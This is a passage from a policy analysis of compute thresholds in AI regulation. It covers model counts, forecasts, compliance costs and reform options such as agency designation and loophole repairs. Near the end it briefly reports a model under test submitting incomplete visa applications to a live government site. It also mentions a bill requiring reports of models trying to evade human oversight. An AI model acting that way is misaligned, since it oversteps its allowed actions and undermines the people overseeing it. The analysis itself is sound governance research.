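| Z.ai | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

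OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are on the list only because of estimates within about 10% of the threshold, so a small error could take them off it. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 operations for one of its models, which would not trigger the EU presumption because it applies only above that figure.

Mistral is the only developer on the list from the European Union. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Judging by these figures, they were mostly concerned about firms that might reach 10^25 later.

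The list is also out of date. In late November 2026 it still had 33 entries and omitted xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes elsewhere as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The count of 33 therefore reflects mid-2025, and today's number is at least that high.

Only three models have an Epoch AI estimate above 10^26 operations: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Based on public evidence, then, only two developers have exceeded the threshold that California and New York use. The true number is probably much higher, because the leading companies have released several generations of models since then and disclose little about how they trained them. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate.

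### Why published counts differ

Researchers count models differently. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts each separate training run as a model, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, as one. EU law takes much the same approach when the same provider does the later training. But a firm that trains another company's model past the threshold, as Cursor probably did with Composer 2, could have to give notice without adding to such a count.

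Many counts also include only notable models. Epoch AI considers a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, or mattered historically. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations, but considered only 156 of them notable. The gap should be much smaller at 10^25 and above, because few models that large go unnoticed.

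*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that published compute estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU total and the definition on the California Department of Technology's website also include later stages such as fine-tuning. A model that took 9 × 10^24 operations to pre-train could therefore be missing from every published list and still be above the EU threshold.

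Compute estimates can also be wrong. Epoch AI describes its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of three, its "likely" ones to within ten and its "speculative" ones to within thirty. When a developer publishes too little for either of the usual methods, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator using the same method would have wrongly suspected the developer of failing to notify.

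None of these lists shows who must file a notice. They include models released long before the EU duty began, and one (Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth) that was still in training. The lists also differ from the group of companies that, according to Mondaq, received requests about training data, because the AI Office did not choose those companies by compute.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

In a projection of model counts published in May 2025, Epoch AI first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from the investment in the cluster, the computing speed per dollar of hardware, and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the frontier. Finally, it drew one random sample for each notable model it expected each year and counted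 how many samples passed each threshold.

They did this for three scenarios. The hardware for the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030 in the median scenario and about $1 trillion in the aggressive one. In the conservative scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion and only one or two developers keep up. The researchers had started with higher spending in the median and aggressive scenarios, but cut it after working out how much electricity all the training runs would need.

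Another forecast from 2025 extrapolates trends in a database of models to the end of 2028 and covers both thresholds. Its main weakness is that the database is an incomplete, non-random sample of models. In the table, Epoch AI's ranges run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario, and the other forecast's ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
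|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Other forecast | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Other forecast | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

The two forecasts are compatible. Epoch AI's median roughly doubles every year between 2027 and 2030, which implies about 118 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028. That is higher than the other forecast's figure of 81 but within its range. Both forecasts extrapolate recent growth, so both would be wrong if that growth stopped.

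The laws apply to developers, but the forecasts are for the number of models. Epoch AI's list has 2.75 models per developer. At that ratio, 165 models above 10^25 would come from about 60 developers. The ratio could easily change, but if it held, even the top of the forecast range, 306 models, would mean only about 110 developers worldwide. Sacks is right that the number will grow, but it would still be far from including most of Silicon Valley.

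The forecasts are hard to assess. The start of 2027 is weeks away, and there appears to be no published count to compare with Epoch AI's median of 30. The three known models above 10^26 are fewer than in even the conservative scenario, but the shortfall mostly reflects how little developers disclose.

The size of the largest run is a slightly better check. The median scenario has it growing 4.6-fold a year, which would take it from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations in February 2025 to about 5 × 10^27 by September 2026. The largest run Epoch AI had on record that month was still Grok 4, at a tenth of the projected size. Some of the gap must be due to secrecy, since press reports associate the leading models with about 10^27 operations, but the projection may also have been too high. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold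 a year since 2024. The largest run can therefore grow 4.6-fold a year only by taking a larger share of the world's chips every year, which cannot continue for long.

### Cheaper computing and bigger budgets

The EU's fixed figure of 10^23 operations covers more models over time. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) found two models above it in 2017, five by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, plus 94 that had probably passed it. Seven months later the total, including the probable ones, had risen from 221 to at least 324.

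Cheaper computing explains only part of the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest cluster grows about three times a year, while total compute grows 4.6 times, so better hardware and longer runs together contribute a factor of only about 1.5. Renting compute does not get cheaper every year either, and H100 rental prices rose over the winter of 2025–26.

Most of the growth comes from developers spending more, including those some way behind the leaders. A company that trained its largest model with 3 × 10^24 operations and now multiplies its compute by 2.3 each year, half the leaders' rate, would pass 10^25 in about seventeen months while falling further behind them.

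In Epoch AI's median scenario, annual releases of notable models grow by only 18% a year. From 2027 to 2029, about 350 notable models would come out and about 205 models would pass 10^26. More than half of all notable models would then exceed a threshold that one known model had passed in early 2025, so the threshold would no longer separate the most advanced models from ordinary ones.

The forecast to 2028 also includes a count of models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. That count stays at about 14 to 16 a year, because the cut-off rises with the largest run.

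### Capable models that stay below the threshold

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, so a capable model can stay under a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that algorithmic improvements are worth as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. At that rate, the compute needed for an equally capable model would halve four times in three years, to about 1.3 × 10^24 operations by March 2026. That is roughly an eighth of the EU threshold, and renting that much compute costs about $2 million. The rate is an average, and the compute needed for some abilities will have fallen much faster than for others.

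How much gains in training efficiency weaken a compute threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the compute needed to reach that level falls every year, and a fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models. If the danger lies in abilities that no model has had before, efficiency matters less, because the leading developers use the same improvements and also have more compute. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is closer to the second idea because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, while the 2023 US order was closer to the first because it listed dangerous tasks.

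*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, even though it took only about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. The argument rests partly on the kind of data ESM3 takes in and produces. One obstacle is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its indicative test for these does not include proteins among the outputs. The US order's separate threshold for biological data, 10^23 operations, was low enough to cover a model like ESM3.

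### The evidence that compute tracks ability

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that compute corresponds to performance, but accepts that abilities rise with compute less smoothly than loss falls. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic until compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped.

Some researchers reply that such jumps come from the scoring, because steady improvement looks sudden if a test gives no credit for nearly right answers. The article answers that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. The dispute changes little for a regulator, because on either view nobody can predict from a compute figure when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

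Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that developers increasingly improve models through cleaner data and better training methods, and that more compute no longer reliably produces a better model. Among her examples, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of large models scored below the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

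These examples compare numbers of parameters, but the thresholds count operations, which also depend on the amount of training data. So the leaderboard shows that size is a bad guide to ability, but it doesn't quite show the same for training compute.

Two of Hooker's other points are stronger. First, no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Second, some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, do get worse with scale, but this happens far below either threshold. A threshold at 10^25 therefore rests on predictions about future dangers, and she asks governments to say which dangers they expect.

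Transformer made a narrower argument for thresholds. It acknowledged that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but said the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair description in 2024.

The link between compute and ability is harder to test now, partly because Epoch AI estimates compute for many of the largest models from their benchmark scores. This method assumes that compute and ability go together. For example, Inflection's own statement implied that Inflection-2.5 took about 8.4 × 10^24 operations, but the model did better than Inflection-2, which took 10^25, so Epoch AI assumed it used at least as much. That may be right, but an estimate made this way can't count as evidence that better models take more compute.

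### What changed in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model up to then on Epoch AI's estimates, at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that many people found the release disappointing and that companies were reportedly no longer getting enough from larger pre-training runs. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the stronger model but reportedly used less training compute. If the reports are right, a regulator who ranked the two models by compute would have put the weaker one first.

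One pair of models from one company doesn't overturn a decade of scaling, and according to the article, the race to scale up pre-training isn't over. Both models also probably used more than 10^25 operations, so the reversal would not have changed which of them needed a notice in the EU. A threshold only has to sort models into two groups, which compute did better than ranking them.

Reinforcement learning is one reason for the change. It can greatly improve a model after pre-training, and the laws include its compute in the total, so a developer does not escape a threshold by moving compute from one stage to the other. But the same total can now produce quite different abilities, depending on how the developer divides it between the stages. Epoch AI gave up estimating the training compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores, because these models use so much extra compute to answer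 each question that the old relation between scores and training compute may not hold.

The compute spent on answers is a bigger problem for thresholds because it isn't counted in the total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that there are limits to how much this compute can improve a model that falls below a threshold. A model like GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase, since performance levels off until researchers find ways to make longer reasoning useful. But the paper also reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, that shows performance still rising after a 10,000-fold increase.

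The effect is hard to account for in a notification duty. The developer knows how much compute it used for training, but it may not know how much a customer will use to generate an answer. The same model could also be harmless for one user and powerful for another.

*Beyond Training*, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists other ways to get advanced abilities while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a trained model. The EU's rules on modified and merged models already cover some of these.

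All of this concerns ability, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that danger is a further step away. There is little data on how ability translates into danger. In June and September 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents and found no detectable increase since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models of the year. Three months is a short time, and a poll of the public would miss an attack on a power company, let alone a near miss in a laboratory. Still, the result suggests that even a large gain in ability may not show up quickly as harm to ordinary people.

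### What a notice costs

The arguments about over-inclusion rely on the assumption that notifying is a burden, but hardly anyone has measured how much of a burden it is for developers. The 5,000 hours a year in the 2024 US draft rule were an estimate. According to a California Assembly analysis, the state's 2024 bill, SB 1047, did "not create exorbitant costs for startups", but the analysis gave no figure.

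BIS's estimate implies 333 hours of work a year for each of 15 companies. At an assumed $150 an hour for a mixture of engineers and lawyers, that would cost each company roughly $50,000, or 0.03% of the cost of renting the chips for one run of 10^26 operations. If BIS underestimated the hours by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 0.3%. An EU notice is a single filing, and if it took as long as one of the four quarterly reports to BIS, it would cost about $12,500, compared with $16 million in chip rental for a run of 10^25 operations.

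The percentages are small because the developer has just paid for a training run. They don't apply to a company that hasn't, such as the Canadian company that becomes a provider because its supplier excluded the EU.

Under the AI Act, the systemic-risk duties cost a provider more than the notice does. The provider owes them whether or not it sends the notice, and they continue for as long as the model is on the market. So a start-up that objects to a threshold of 10^25 operations is mostly objecting to these duties.

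These documents also don't measure their cost, which would be hard to measure because developers would do some of the work without the law. The California analysis argued that the risk assessments in SB 1047 largely matched what developers already claimed to do. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice and are carrying it out. A large company with its own safety team would pay only for the extra work, while a start-up training its first model above 10^25 operations might have to hire a team. An average across all providers would hide that difference, so a useful study would have to report small providers' costs separately.

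## Ways to narrow the reach, and what each lets through

A start-up that objects to a compute threshold may want a higher number, a different test or lighter duties after the notice. A company that only resells a model may want to be excused because it never had the compute figure. Lawmakers can grant any of these requests, but each change lets some capable models go unreported.

### Raising the number

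Under Article 51, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They wanted it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they thought 10^25 would cover too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

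By Epoch AI's estimates, the higher figure would exempt all but two (xAI and Anthropic) of the twelve developers known to have passed 10^25. OpenAI, Google and Meta may well have larger models that they have not described, so the other seven would benefit most clearly: Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection, ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco. The last four are very large companies that could easily afford to comply. Cursor would also benefit, since the estimates for its Composer models are all well below 10^26.

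The case for raising the threshold depends on how many models the AI Office can examine. Erben and colleagues forecast that between 25 and about 2,000 models would have passed 10^25 by August 2026. Epoch AI's list, though incomplete, has only 33 such models. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) expect the number of providers to remain manageable for the AI Office. They suggest that the Commission rely less on the compute threshold as it learns to judge capabilities directly.

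A higher threshold lets through models that reach advanced abilities with less compute. Erben and colleagues would rely on the Commission's power to designate those models individually. They regard lowering the threshold as a last resort, because it would also bring in many old models that nobody worries about.

### The cost of a slow review

According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so the Commission would have to allow for a doubling between reviews even if it held them every six months.

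Fixed review dates give developers a timetable, but Erben and colleagues warn that developers may schedule training runs and announcements around them. A permanent expert body could respond faster, though a developer might face a new threshold mid-project. Erben and colleagues suggest two reviews a year in their summary but lean towards continuous assessment in their detailed analysis. To limit surprises, regulators could publish non-binding forecasts of how the threshold may change.

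The Commission has had the recommendation since 2025 and has not yet changed the figure.

California may be slower, since its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*, the department's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027 and must consider technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. If the legislature adopted a recommendation from the first review on the same calendar, the new definition would apply from January 2028. By then the largest run could be four or five times as big.

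The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would add another delay. A higher threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published, and it would not cancel duties that had already arisen.

### A threshold tied to the largest model

Lawmakers could avoid having to review the threshold by letting it move automatically. Erben and colleagues give the example of one set at one-tenth of the largest known training run. According to the forecast to 2028 described earlier, about 14 to 16 models a year would exceed such a threshold, which is close to the number they want to identify.

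If the largest run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates put five developers at or above that figure: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. If the largest run is closer to 10^27, as press reports suggest, the threshold would be 10^26, and only xAI and Anthropic would still meet it, based on the public record. Someone would therefore have to establish what the largest run is before the rule could be applied.

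The AI Office could do this using the notices it receives. But if it published a threshold of exactly one-tenth of the record, competitors could work out how much compute the leader had used. Erben and colleagues also suggest following the industry's overall growth trend, which would reveal less about any one company.

One concern about tying the threshold to the largest training run on record is that a moving threshold would make planning harder. Most of the uncertainty would favour developers, however, because the record can only rise. A developer whose planned run was below the threshold when training began would still be below it at the end, unless it used more compute than planned. Another concern is that leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. A laboratory that announced a record run would raise the threshold for everyone, including for its own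 smaller models.

A threshold that rises as training runs grow works badly if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 operations could help a novice make a pathogen. If a rival's run of 10^28 operations raised the threshold to 10^27, the first model's developer would no longer have notification duties, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

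### Letting an agency choose the models

An agency can also name the covered models itself. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed this on 25 June 2026 in a bill that would apply only to models and developers the Commerce Department has designated. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the department 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and make the designations. Moran's press release, published in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, describes only capability thresholds, but the bill would also let the department use compute.

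A designated developer would have to report certain events within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing they had occurred. These include a model trying to evade human oversight, theft of its parameters, and near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. The developer would also have to report some dangerous abilities, such as helping people build biological weapons, even if nothing had gone wrong. The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue could owe all of it after ten days. The department would have to consider the gravity of the violation and any good-faith effort to comply.

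Under designation, developers don't have to count operations or judge whether their own models are dangerous. It would exempt the developer of a harmless weather model even if training took 10^27 operations. It could also exempt most people who modify models, since the bill covers someone who substantially modifies a designated model only if the department decides that the change makes the model meet a threshold.

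This approach is weak because the department has to find the models first. A developer that the department has not designated owes no report, even if it discovers that its model can help design a weapon. The department would consult developers and outside experts, but it would be most likely to overlook a small company that nobody thought to ask about. The bill also requires the department to designate by regulation, which usually takes months, while leading developers release new models several times a year.

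Congress is unlikely to act on this version. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page lists one sponsor and no action after referral to a House committee. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the shape of the Democrats' AI legislation as unclear.

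Some capability tests leave the judgement to developers. A draft U.S. Senate bill (2026), posted on Senator Mark Warner's website, defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The developer of a modest open model might struggle to rule out such a modification.

An early draft of California's SB 1047 tried to combine capability with compute. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered models that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. As algorithms improved, models could have met that test with less compute, so the threshold would have tracked capability instead of a fixed amount of compute. But developers would have had to compare their models with a 2024 model on general benchmarks, and the final bill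 returned to fixed figures.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds as both over- and under-inclusive, yet they prefer a clear rule to a qualitative test with several parts, which they think would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. Recent American practice offers some support for their concern about uncertainty. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly stopping releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria" (ARI, 2026).

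The White House has also begun to demand reports when incidents occur. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that its Super Intelligence Force told AI developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The task force has not yet designed the reporting process. An event-based duty requires nothing of developers whose models cause no incidents, but it gives the government no warning before the first incident.

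### Covering companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. The revenue conditions in California and New York adopt this approach only in part, because they apply only to developers that have already passed a compute threshold.

If a law replaced the compute threshold with a company test, a developer could tell from its accounts whether it was covered, and disputes about synthetic data or merged models would no longer matter. The law would also keep working if new abilities came from something other than larger pre-training runs. Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on training compute depend on developers continuing to scale up pre-training, and that evidence is growing that this period is ending. The evidence is mixed, but lawmakers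 would not have to settle the question to use a company test.

A company-size test exempts start-ups, most developers that modify existing models, and companies that only build a model into a product. Whether it exempts data center owners depends on how the law defines size. If AI spending included buildings and chips, a data center owner that rented out machines could count as a large AI developer. The FRONTIER Act counts only spending on AI development.

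A company test entirely misses small developers with dangerous models, and this gap matters more as algorithms improve. It also doesn't require large developers to notify the authority when they start training a new model. For that notice, lawmakers still need a rule for deciding which models to report, which may again be a compute threshold.

Meyers and colleagues suggest using a model's number of users, which is easy to measure and hard to manipulate. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, supported their project, although the authors take sole responsibility for its views. The EU uses user numbers for online platforms, but the measure works less well for AI models. An unreleased model has no users, and a developer that publishes its model's parameters cannot count the people who run it on their own machines.

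### Excusing people who cannot know the figure

A knowledge requirement limits the duty to people who know, or could reasonably find out, that a model is above the threshold. It would help the Canadian company described earlier and any modifier who now has to use the Commission's fallback figures because the base model came with no compute figure.

A rule that required actual knowledge would give people a reason not to ask how much compute a model used. An original developer could also shield its customers from the duty by keeping its compute figure secret. The US knowledge standards for cloud companies and investors avoid this, but they leave innocent customers and companies with the burden of inquiries.

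It is also unclear when a modifier counts as able to find out a base model's training compute. Epoch AI's estimates are rough enough that if it put a model at 9 × 10^24 operations, a modifier could reasonably believe the true figure was above or below 10^25. Lawmakers could remove much of this difficulty by requiring the original developer to publish its total, which would take very little extra work because the developer has to calculate it anyway.

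For a company that trains its own model, a knowledge requirement mainly affects when it must notify. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be sure one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will exceed the threshold.

### A light notice with heavier duties later

Regulators can keep the threshold low if exceeding it costs developers little. Erben and colleagues propose three filings: a short notice when the developer commits the machines, typically three to four weeks before training; a fuller one when training ends; and another when the model is final. They think a developer usually can't be certain of exceeding the threshold until slightly after the first notice is due, so some notices would concern models that end up below it. At the earlier estimate of about $12,500 per filing, those notices would cost little.

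The EU's notification requirement is already light, but the systemic-risk duties apply before the Commission reviews the model. To make the whole arrangement light, lawmakers would have to postpone those duties until after that review.

Postponement could reduce the incentive to avoid the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn fear that some developers will stop training just below it, leaving their models more error-prone, or choose designs that use less compute to escape the rules. A cheap filing gives a company little reason to do either, though the duties that follow might.

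The authority may be slow to decide. If duties wait for its decision, an overloaded office would exempt every developer by default, and someone could steal a dangerous model's parameters before any security duty applied. If the duties apply until the decision, as they do now, the delay burdens developers of harmless models. Lawmakers could apply the security duty from the start and postpone the rest, which would protect the model during the wait with less burden on developers.

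### Closing the loopholes

The remedies so far make a threshold catch fewer people. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos address the opposite problem, capable models that stay below the threshold. They examine fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models (distillation is the best-known example), using more compute for each answer, and expansion. In expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model, and the larger model learns faster than it would if trained from scratch.

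They propose adjusting the threshold for each technique. The table applies their adjustments to the EU's 10^25 threshold and shows the computing cost, at the earlier rental price, of the cheapest project each adjusted threshold could reach.

| Technique | Saving in training compute | Proposed rule | Cheapest project reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not applicable | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute | $2.1 million |
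| Reuse | Up to about tenfold | Threshold of 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| Expansion | 20% to 76% | Threshold of 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | $8.2 million or $3.3 million |
| More compute per answer | About a hundredfold | Convert the extra work into training compute | $163,000 |

The 15% figure comes from scaling laws. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that a 2% improvement in loss, large enough to rule out chance, takes about 14.4% more training compute. They would ignore fine-tuning below that level because it rarely gives a model new general abilities and is too common to track. At the end of 2024, the sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that some methods improve a model drastically with 1% or less of the original compute, and a 15% rule would miss those.

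If the EU replaced its one-third rule with this one, it would close the gap described earlier, in which a modifier or chain of modifiers can take a model past 10^25 without anyone having to report it. But the rule would also reach smaller modifiers, because the least a modifier could spend to cross 10^25 and have to report it would fall from about $4.1 million to $2.1 million. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that only large organisations could afford enough fine-tuning to come under their rule, since 15% of a run of 10^26 operations costs more than $15 million. That holds for the US threshold they had in mind, but not for the EU's, which is ten times lower.

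The evidence for the tenfold adjustment for reused models is weaker. Some of it comes from distilled models that are much smaller than their teachers, and a smaller model is not necessarily as capable. In the direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos present, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Adjusting for that result would set the EU threshold for distilled models at 4 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^24. They acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure these savings.

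They would also cover every model that learned from a teacher above the threshold, whatever its own size. Meyers and colleagues' reason for this is that a smaller model probably inherits some of the larger one's risks. But it would bring in very small developers. A team of six at Microsoft made Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, using answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, so the rule would have covered Orca's developers in the EU. Developers in their position would also need to know how much compute the teacher had used, which OpenAI has not disclosed for GPT-4.

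Pistillo and Villalobos consider the wider coverage manageable. At the end of 2024, they counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10^25 operations and fewer than 40 above 10^24. Those counts cover developers who had trained large models, while the repair is meant to reach people who avoid doing so. They acknowledge that the number could grow significantly because reuse is cheap.

Their rule for answers would be the hardest to apply. A model trained with 10^23 operations could count as a 10^25 model if it used a thousand times the normal compute per answer. They note that hundreds of models exceed 10^23 and that monitoring them would be difficult. A customer's choice of how much compute to use could also bring a developer under the rule.

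*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly argues that excluding repeated calculations and discarded branches of training lets developers leave out much of the work behind a model. Including both in the EU count would make the rules harder to game, but a developer with a final run of 8 × 10^24 operations and failed attempts of 3 × 10^24 would then have to give notice, even though the model itself would be no more capable.

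### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Harmless models caught | Capable models missed | Predictability | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the EU figure to 10^26 | Fewer, until more developers reach it | More, as algorithms improve | Good between reviews | Provider must rebut the presumption |
| One-tenth of the largest run | Few | Models as capable as last year's leaders | Depends on knowing the largest run | Provider, if the presumption stays |
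| Agency designation | Fewest, if the agency tests well | Models the agency has not found | Poor before designation, good afterwards | Agency must justify its choice |
| Company size | Harmless models from large companies | Dangerous models from small ones | Good | Company needs only its accounts |
| Knowledge requirement | Fewer among modifiers and resellers | Models whose providers avoid asking | Depends on what people should have known | Authority must show knowledge |
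| Light notice, later duties | Many, at little cost | Few, if the authority acts quickly | Good for the notice, poor for later duties | Authority, if duties wait for its decision |
| Loophole repairs | More | Fewer | Poor, as the adjustments are disputed | Developer must document how it built the model |

The start-up in the earlier example, with $20 million in revenue and a model of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, would not have to give notice under a threshold of 10^26, a threshold of one-tenth of the largest run, or any of the company tests. Under a light notice, it would spend about $12,500 and wait to learn whether it had further duties. If it had built the model by distillation, the fix for reused models would lower the 10^26 threshold to 10^25, and the start-up would have to give notice.
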